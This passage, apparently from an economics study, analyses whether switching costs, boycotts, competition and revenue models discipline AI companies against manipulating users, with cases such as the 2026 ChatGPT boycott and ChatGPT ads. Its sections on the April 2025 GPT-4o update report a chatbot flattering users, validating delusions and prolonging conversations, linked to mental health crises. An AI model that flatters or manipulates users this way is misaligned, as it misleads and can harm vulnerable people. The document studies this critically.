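Let S be the switching cost, which is whatever the user loses in money, effort, stored data or attachment by moving to a rival. Let h be the harm the user perceives each month, and β the user's discount factor, which works like the company's δ. If the harm would continue indefinitely and an equally good rival doesn't manipulate, the user should leave when

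h/(1−β) > S

Suppose S is 60, β is 0.95 and h is 2. The harm adds up to 40, which is less than S, so the user stays. The total would reach 60 if the harm rose to 3 a month, so the company could raise it to just under 3 without losing any of these users, even if they all knew what it was doing.

The limit doubles to 6 a month if the user perceives only half the harm, if the best rival does half as much harm, or if β is 0.9. It falls to 2 if the rival's product is worth 1 more a month to the user.

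Switching costs can also grow. Someone who installed a companion app yesterday can delete it without losing anything. If S rises by 5 a month as the app learns about them, the harm they will tolerate rises by 0.25 a month and reaches 3 after a year. If the user always expects future months to be like the current one, the company could increase its manipulation at that pace without ever giving them a reason to leave.

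Users differ in how much they would lose by leaving (S), and this determines the exit response λ. Among users who notice a harm of 2 a month, those with an S below 40 leave. If S is spread evenly from 0 to 120, that is one in three of them.

### Low prices first, exploitation later

In a 1995 article and a 2007 survey with Joseph Farrell, the economist Paul Klemperer studied how companies compete when customers face switching costs. Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) cites both for the conclusion that switching costs soften competition and entrench established firms. In such markets, companies typically charge little to win customers, then exploit them once they are unlikely to leave.

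In the example above, a company can take 3 a month from each locked-in user. If it discounts the future at the same rate as the user, that income is worth 60 today, so rivals will offer each new user up to 60 in free months or below-cost prices. A user who foresees the monthly losses gets the money back in advance.

Manipulation usually harms users more than it earns the company, though. A guilt appeal might cause 3 worth of wasted time and distress but earn the company only 2. Companies would then offer at most 40 to attract a new user, who would still end up 20 worse off. The offer will be even smaller if the company can't set a price below zero, as with the free apps that Heidhues and colleagues analysed.

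A company that treats all its users alike has to choose between exploiting existing users and attracting new ones. The more users it already has, the more it gains from exploiting them. A new company has no existing users to exploit, so it has a strong incentive to behave well until it has grown.

### What holds users of AI products

An assistant that remembers a user's projects, preferences and family is more useful than one that starts from nothing. *The Memory Wars* (2025) likens losing that memory to "a cognitive amputation".

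*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that the loss is psychological as well as practical when the memory includes intimate disclosures and ways of coping. Both works argue the point without measuring it.

Zou came closer to a measurement by surveying 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. They rated the reasons for their choice of assistant, apparently out of five. Across assistants, the lowest score for switching costs was 2.9, from Gemini's users, and the lowest for habit was 3.3, from Claude's users. So both reasons matter at least moderately to most users, but nobody can convert such a rating into a value of S.

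People's responses to a price rise give a rough idea of S in dollars. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% would switch to a competitor, 15% would stop using AI tools, 22% would move to a cheaper plan and 44% would carry on paying. On a $20 plan, the rise is $5 a month, which has a present value of $100 if β is 0.95. If those who would switch think the rival is as good, their S is below $100. Those who would stay may have a higher S, or may think ChatGPT is worth $5 a month more than its rivals. The answers are hypothetical and come from a small group of enthusiasts.

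At work, the person using the product often isn't the one who can cancel it. In Zou's survey, 20% of people who used Microsoft's Copilot had a plan that their employer or school paid for, compared with 7% of ChatGPT users. Colleagues also have to switch products together. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI launched a shared workspace for people and AI agents, shared tasks, and access to ChatGPT inside the office chat programs Slack and Teams. Subscribers can also spend their ChatGPT allowance inside 16 partners' products, so cancelling now affects their use of those products too. It is too early to know how many customers these features will keep from leaving.

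Attachment may be the hardest switching cost to reduce, because a rival can copy a user's data but not the character the user is fond of. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) documents users' campaign to bring back GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it. But companion apps generally lose customers quickly, so attachment probably makes a minority of users very reluctant to leave and has little effect on most.

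A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to someone whose friends all use a different one. Assistant memory is an ordinary switching cost, which a user can overcome alone. *The Memory Wars* describes it as a new kind of network effect, but a person whose assistant knows them well loses nothing when a stranger stops using it. Shared workspaces are closer to a real network effect.

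### Products that users wish didn't exist

Network effects can keep people using a product they would like to see disappear. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The researchers asked the students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully.

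Students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if everyone else kept using them. The same students would have paid $28 to have other students deactivate TikTok along with them, and $10 for Instagram. Economists would normally conclude from the first two amounts that the apps make their users better off, but the second two suggest they may not.

For TikTok, these averages imply that being without the app while others use it is $87 worse than nobody having it. Students therefore stay on TikTok mostly to avoid being left out, and each student who stays makes leaving worse for the others. In the exit rule, S is high for any student who considers leaving without the others, and λ can be close to zero even though users know that the product harms them.

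Chatbots mostly lack this trap, because nobody needs friends on the same service to get help with a tax form. A milder version might exist for AI as a whole. A student who gives up chatbots while classmates keep using them may fall behind, and might prefer that nobody had them. But the student can switch to another company's chatbot, which is all that market discipline requires. The trap would matter more if a whole class or office had to share one company's workspace.

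### How many people already use a rival

Using several competing products at once, which economists call multi-homing, makes it easier to leave any one of them. Someone who already uses Gemini for some tasks doesn't have to learn it before quitting ChatGPT, and can compare the two chatbots' answers for signs of flattery.

About one AI user in five was using at least two chatbot apps in early 2026, according to the data firm Apptopia (2026). Survey figures are higher because the questions were different. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Awan and colleagues, who recruited largely through technology forums, found that 82% of their participants had used two or more in the previous six months. They conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can just open another browser tab.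 That is true for a quick question, but switching is harder for a user with a year of conversations stored in one app.

Far fewer people pay for several AI products than use several. The venture capital firm a16z cites data showing that only 9% of consumers pay for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. A company therefore faces more competition for a user's next question than for their subscription.

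Market shares have moved quickly. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the global market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

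A falling share doesn't prove that people are leaving, because new users may choose a rival and old ones may add a second app. But ChatGPT's mobile app had also lost daily US users for four months in a row, so some people did leave or use it less. The most likely reasons were better rival products and Google's ability to put Gemini on Android phones. People do switch when they see something better, so lock-in can't be very strong for most of them. This doesn't show whether they would also switch to escape manipulation.

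### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest test so far of whether users will punish an AI company came in February 2026. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

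Altman said that OpenAI's contract contained the same core limits, but many users still saw it as opportunism. The slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" spread on Reddit and X, along with guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

Lee (2026) published Sensor Tower's figures for the weekend in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Those in the table are all for the United States.

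| Measure | Change on Saturday 28 February from the day before |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | +295% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews in Apple's App Store | +775% |
| ChatGPT downloads | −13% |
| ChatGPT daily users | −13% |
| Claude downloads | +51% |

Claude reached first place in the US App Store that weekend, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. It had already risen from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and had stayed there. Apptopia credits Claude's rise mainly to a better product and campaigns to get people to install it.

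The 295% rise in uninstalls was from a number that is normally small. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise makes it about four in 1,000. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. By Sunday, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Ekpotu (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* that OpenAI had lost millions of customers in a weekend because of the contract, but these figures don't establish that.

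OpenAI responded to the boycott within three days, long before any loss could have shown up in its accounts. On Monday, Altman wrote that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*. He also announced plans to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Bad publicity and unhappy employees may have influenced him as much as lost users did.

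### What lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of the US App Store on 9 March, with Claude second, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February. Altman put the figure at 1.2 billion on 29 September, according to Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026).

OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but the boycott didn't cause it to miss its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users. The Information reported in late July that ChatGPT was only then approaching a billion, seven months after the target date. OpenAI had therefore missed the target at the end of 2025, two months before the boycott began.

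Survey and revenue data don't suggest that worldwide growth is hiding large, lasting losses in the United States, where most of the anger was. In Zou's June survey, 86% of American AI users had used ChatGPT in the past month, and 58% used it as their main assistant. In the third quarter, it earned more from in-app purchases than any other app, both in the United States and worldwide (吳, 2026, *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*).

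Claude's lasting gains seem to have been larger than ChatGPT's losses. Claude had 245 million monthly users by the end of May and was eighth in the world by app revenue in the third quarter. Nobody can say how much of this came from the boycott, since Anthropic also released new models.

Zou's survey suggests that trust and use can diverge because a company's good reputation is slow to reach people who don't use its product. The survey was taken four months after a national controversy that made Anthropic look good. Among people who ranked both companies for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT. But only 41% of people who had heard of Claude and never used it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT among people who had never used it was 54%. Part of the gap between Claude's users and non-users may exist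 because people who already trust Claude are more likely to try it.

In the deterrence condition, d was effectively 1 for the Pentagon contract, because OpenAI announced it. Suppose the company had permanently lost 1% of its users to the boycott, or around ten million people. With future profit at 90, as in the starting case, the expected loss would be 0.9, compared with a gain of 5.

It would be harder to organise a boycott over most manipulation. The contract was public and easy to explain, and a well-known rival had just refused similar terms. Companies don't announce flattery, and every major chatbot does it to some extent. But the contract didn't make ChatGPT any worse to use. Investors in the study by Armour and colleagues expected customers to forgive harm to outsiders more readily than harm to themselves, so users might react more strongly to proof that a chatbot had been manipulating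 them personally.

### Making it easier to take data along

If people stay with a product because it stores their data, governments can require the company to let them take that data with them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided, and to have the company send it directly to another where technically feasible. Under official guidance, this right does not cover what the company has inferred from the data. That could leave out much of a chatbot's memory, such as a note that the user worries about money.

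Companies trying to win users have their own reasons to make switching easy. Anthropic had released a tool for importing memories from other assistants by the time of the boycott. AI agents could soon do most of the remaining work of switching. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in will disappear where the only obstacle is the work of moving data, but survive where a company won't export the data or other people refuse to move.

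*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that the effort of downloading personal data and the cost of having a model process it may currently deter most users. It expects engineers to solve these problems.

In theory, portability could make a large difference. Among the users whose switching cost S ranges evenly from 0 to 120, suppose one in ten notices a harm of 2 a month. A third of those who notice leave, so the company gains 5 by manipulating and expects to lose 3. If portability halves everyone's switching cost, two-thirds leave, the expected loss rises to 6, and manipulation becomes unprofitable.

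The evidence that portability would raise switching is indirect and not very encouraging. During the boycott, people had a strong motive, a free alternative, an import tool and step-by-step guides, and nearly all of them stayed. Many users may also never learn that they have a right to portability. In Zou's survey, more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on those conversations. Knowing the answer was a stronger predictor of how many privacy tools people used than a one-point difference in concern.

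Portability could also weaken the deterrent by increasing competition. In the example, if easier switching cut the company's normal profit from 10 to 5 a period, the expected loss would fall back to 3 and manipulation would be profitable again. Klein and Leffler's point that companies need a profit margin to stay honest applies here too.

Easier switching also helps people leave for bad reasons. Someone whose chatbot told them their business plan is weak could move their whole history to a more flattering rival in a few minutes, and the rival would have a record of what they like to hear from the first conversation.

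## Short-term metrics and competition for growth

The deterrence condition treats a company as a single decision-maker who knows what manipulation will earn and cost over many years. In practice, the people choosing between two versions of a chatbot have a few weeks of data and a quarterly target. They can pick the version that will lose the company more customers, even if no one means to mistreat users.

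### A test that ends too soon

Companies usually make this choice with an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Suppose a company gives 100,000 users a more flattering chatbot for two weeks while another 100,000 keep the old one. The flattered users send 5% more messages and are no more likely to quit, so the company adopts the new version.

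Suppose the company had kept each group on its version for a year. The old version loses 1% of its users a month throughout. The new version loses users at the same rate for two months, but then some tire of the praise or regret following the chatbot's advice, and the rate rises to 3% a month.

| Time since launch | Users left, old version | Users left, new version | Messages from the new version's group, compared with the old |
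|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 99,500 | 99,500 | +5% |
| Three months | 97,000 | 95,100 | +3% |
| Six months | 94,100 | 86,800 | −3% |
| Twelve months | 88,600 | 72,300 | −14% |

The new version falls behind in the fifth month, and after a year it has lost about 16,000 more users. A manager judged on quarterly growth still gets credit for the 3%, and may have changed jobs by the time the new version falls behind.

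A year-long test would catch this, but AI products rarely stay the same for a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in less than twelve months. Even a long test would miss the damage from bad publicity. If a newspaper exposes the flattery, some people in both groups read about it and leave, so the comparison shows no difference.

Fundraising makes the early gain larger and more urgent. Suppose a company with revenue of $100 million a year sells new shares three months after the launch, and investors value it at 20 times its revenue. If revenue has risen by 3% along with use, that adds $60 million to the company's valuation, although it has earned only about $1 million extra so far. Investors who suspect that results are inflated won't necessarily stop the practice. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989)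 showed that if investors assume every company inflates its current results, a company that doesn't will look worse than it is, so each company has a reason to do it.

### How OpenAI came to release a flatterer

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation of the update, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

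In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to measure ChatGPT's audience. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told reporters that this was controversial because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria, such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse.

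Engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests on a small share of users, measuring ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A version known inside the company as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. If this is right, OpenAI knew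 more before the launch than its own account suggests. Either way, OpenAI admits that it launched the model because of good numbers, despite expert testers' doubts.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started at once. To mock the chatbot, one user asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce its flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

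OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The second, on 2 May, promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, try out some updates on volunteers and announce even subtle changes. Until then, it had not tested models for sycophancy before launch, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

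### What the public caught and what it missed

Through market discipline alone, users got a bad product withdrawn within days, without help from any regulator or court. As with the Pentagon contract, OpenAI acted long before it could have known how many customers it would lose.

But users had also chosen HH, since the A/B test that favoured it measured their reactions. One possible explanation for the reversal is that the testers each saw praise for their own ideas, while the public saw the same praise given to the idea of a soggy cereal café. People value a compliment much less once they know that everybody gets it. It's also possible that most users liked HH throughout and that OpenAI gave way to a vocal minority. OpenAI rolled HH back too soon for anyone to find out whether daily use would have fallen.

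The protest also led OpenAI to remove only the most obvious flattery. The version it restored, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG was still the default when the worst cases that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported were unfolding that spring and summer. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody knows how many of these crises a franker model would have prevented.

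People in that situation don't show up in usage figures as a problem. A study by OpenAI and MIT had already found that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes used ChatGPT the most, on average. Heavy use may be more a symptom than a cause, but either way, a company that measures success by how often people return will count a user in trouble as a success.

OpenAI's decision would be hard to explain as simply an error, without reference to incentives. OpenAI did lack a test that it should have had, and it apologised. But it also had a warning from the people it employed to give one, and it gave more weight to a rise in daily use.

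### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

Many users hated the change. They called the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. In October, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

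The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Turley's message is the best available evidence that making a chatbot safer can reduce its usage, but it is weak evidence. The investigation gives no figures for how usage changed after the switch to GPT-5. Gemini was also improving and taking market share that autumn, and some people disliked GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to safety.

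OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates the model's popularity, because only subscribers could choose it. If 5% of users subscribed, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that the company also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and the #keep4o movement called its removal a "calculated breach of trust" in a press release.

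Not all of these people were asking to be flattered. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of them. Other users had spent months building their work around GPT-4o's quirks and objected to losing it without warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest as a grief reaction driven by attachment. The posts suggest it was partly grief and partly an ordinary complaint about a supplier discontinuing a product.

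OpenAI now lets users pick a base style such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. It says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped the two models that followed GPT-5. These settings are a fair answer for people who know what they are choosing, but most people never change a default, and those who turn the warmth all the way up may include the people it harms.

Customer pressure therefore worked in both directions within a year. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update that flattered users clumsily, then helped persuade the company to bring back an older model that flattered them more subtly and to make that model's successors warmer. Of OpenAI's responses, its promise to block launches over bad behaviour is the most likely to help users, but they can't check whether the company keeps it, because outsiders seldom hear about the versions a company decides not to release.

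### How rivals help and hurt

Turley put the pressure down to competition. In theory, rivals can make a company either more honest or less.

Competitors help by giving dissatisfied users somewhere to go. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) shows how this can remove a company's temptation to exploit an excellent reputation. Suppose a complaint lowers users' belief that a chatbot is honest from 99% to 96%. If there is no other chatbot, they will keep using it. If an equally good one with a clean record costs the same, even this small drop is a reason to switch. The threat of losing customers is also harsh on honest firms, because customers in Hörner's model leave even those that were merely unlucky. It would be weaker for AI products than in the model, since few users would give up a year of stored conversations over such a small drop.

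Competition can weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation by reducing the profit that makes the reputation worth keeping. Klein and Leffler thought that buyers would preserve the price premium for high quality by distrusting low prices. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, found that this protection can fail when firms compete for market share, because they may cut prices until the premium disappears. Firms then have too little profit at stake to make high quality worth maintaining.

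Bar-Isaac (2005) combined the two effects in *Imperfect Competition and Reputational Commitment* and found that more competition can either strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to behave well. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. As in the starting case of the deterrence condition, d is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and the gain from manipulating is 5.

| Market | Profit per period (π) | Exit response (λ) | Expected loss | Does manipulating pay? |
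|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant company | 20 | 0.05 | 4.5 | Yes |
| A few strong rivals | 10 | 0.4 | 18 | No |
| Many near-identical rivals | 1 | 0.9 | 4.05 | Yes |

Customers of the dominant company have no alternative, and although customers of the near-identical rivals leave readily, each departure reduces a rival's profit very little.

The market for general chatbots looks most like the middle row in its number of competitors, but not in its profits. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, the only profitable quarter it disclosed. Such a company is mostly protecting profit that it hopes to make later, so its good behaviour depends heavily on patience and on investors continuing to believe that the profit will come.

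### Competing to be harder to put down

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models companies that compete for users' time and can make their services more addictive. In the model, a more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but each extra minute on it is harder to resist.

Ichihashi and Kim showed that when attention is scarce, more competition can lower the quality of services. Suppose someone has two hours free every evening. If only one companion app exists, it gets both hours whatever it does, so it gains nothing by becoming more addictive. If there are two apps, each gets an hour, and either could take another twenty minutes from its rival by adding a few addictive features. If both add them, each still gets an hour, but both apps are worse for the user. Ichihashi and Kim also found that limits on use can help, and so can letting the services charge a fee,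 because what people will pay for a service depends on how much they benefit from it.

The model fits an app that people open because they are lonely or bored, but it fits a tax assistant badly, because the user wants to finish quickly and will prefer whichever assistant is fastest. Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophancy hasn't been rising from one generation of models to the next, so there is no clear sign yet of this kind of race among general chatbots, and companion apps are a better place to look for one.

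### What each way of earning money rewards

Ichihashi and Kim's finding about fees suggests that the source of a company's revenue matters as much as the number of its rivals. The revenue source changes both the gain from manipulating (g) and the profit lost when a customer leaves (π).

| Revenue model | What manipulation can earn | What a departing customer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Renewals and upgrades, but longer chats only add to costs | The monthly fee, minus the cost of serving that user |
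| Payment by amount of use | Extra billable work, such as needlessly long answers | The profit on all that customer's later use |
| Advertising | More time in which to show ads, and more purchases through them | A few dollars a year |
| Extras sold during a chat | Purchases made under emotional pressure | Almost nothing for most users, a lot for the few big spenders |
| Business contracts | Renewals, if staff like being flattered | Often a very large sum |

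ChatGPT's ads were earning OpenAI revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The average is higher among users who see ads, since many don't, but the annual rate was only $2 billion before the holidays. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan brings in $240 a year, as much as 96 average users bring in through ads. A business that spends $100,000 a year brings in as much as 40,000 average users, and Anthropic had 11,900 customers above that level, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Profits could compare differently from these revenues, but a company will clearly take more trouble to keep a large business customer happy than a free user.

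Advertising gives a company some reason to keep its free users content, because the company loses a little money when one of them leaves. But advertising also gives it a reason to prolong their conversations.

A company that charges by use could be tempted to do unnecessary work, much as a mechanic might replace parts that still function. But large customers watch their bills and can compare suppliers. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. It would have little reason to promote that saving if it made its money by inflating bills.

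Business contracts aren't always good for the person talking to the model either. A shop that licenses a model to answer its customers may want the model to be pushy, and the AI company then serves the shop well by helping it manipulate those customers.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024, Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI. By July 2025 he was "not totally against" it, according to Digiday's timeline, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid plan.

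OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out rules for ads in ChatGPT. Ads are labelled, appear separately from the answer and don't influence it, and advertisers can't see conversations. In the first tests, OpenAI excluded users it believed were under 18 and kept ads away from topics such as health and politics. It also stated that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That is compatible with the memo of October 2025, because a target for daily users concerns how many people come back, not how long they stay, but people who come back often also tend to stay longer.

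A labelled ad beneath an answer isn't manipulation as long as the rules are followed, because the user sees it, knows that somebody paid for it and can ignore it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI has built the system that picks ads separately from the one that writes replies, although a language model reads the conversation to choose suitable ads.

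OpenAI may loosen its advertising rules as ad revenue grows. ChatGPT ads reached 89 countries in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) linked the expansion to raising revenue before a possible stock market listing, which is when a company has the most to gain from strong quarterly results.

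OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most ad campaigns are now priced per click or use bidding optimised for outcomes such as a sale. These campaigns are worth more when users act on ads more readily, so OpenAI stands to gain if conversations leave people readier to buy. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad resembles the material around it.

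If payments did influence the answers, users would struggle to notice, as the participants in *Ads that Talk Back* did. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and in August it reported that those measures remained strong. These results are reassuring about labelled ads but wouldn't be about hidden ones, because people lose trust only when they find out, and users' first reactions also looked good in April 2025.

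### Anthropic's promise not to sell ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out advertising in Claude, including sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers and product placement that users didn't ask for. In its example, a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled ads would give it a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short.

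AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy* reports that Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign on the subject "dishonest" and accused the company of selling an expensive product to rich people. He has a point about access, because advertising pays for free use by a very large number of people who can't or won't subscribe, and some of them would otherwise have a worse assistant or none.

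Anthropic has little to gain financially from breaking its promise to keep ads out of Claude. At $2.50 a year for each of the 245 million people who used Claude in May, ads would bring in about $600 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, so losing 1% of its existing business would cancel out the gain. The promise also makes a breach easier to punish. Anthropic paid to tell a national television audience that ads don't belong in a chatbot, so people would notice if ads appeared, and rivals would point them out. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the campaign is part of the bond that Anthropic would forfeit.

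The same arithmetic makes the promise weaker evidence of Anthropic's character. A company that earns its money from businesses gives up very little revenue by refusing ads, so a purely selfish company in Anthropic's position might make the same promise. The promise would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept it when ads were worth 10% or 20% of revenue.

That could happen if business revenue faltered. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that these commitments and the stock market listing could test the company's stance. The promise also leaves room for a retreat, since Anthropic says only that it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach.

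Anthropic's ownership gives it some protection from impatient shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like the maker of Flourish. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore can't easily force the company to sell ads to make up for a bad quarter. But the founders could choose to, and Mowshowitz thinks they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

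The promise covers only advertising. Claude's subscribers also decide each month whether to renew, and they may be more likely to do so if the chatbot agrees with them slightly too often.
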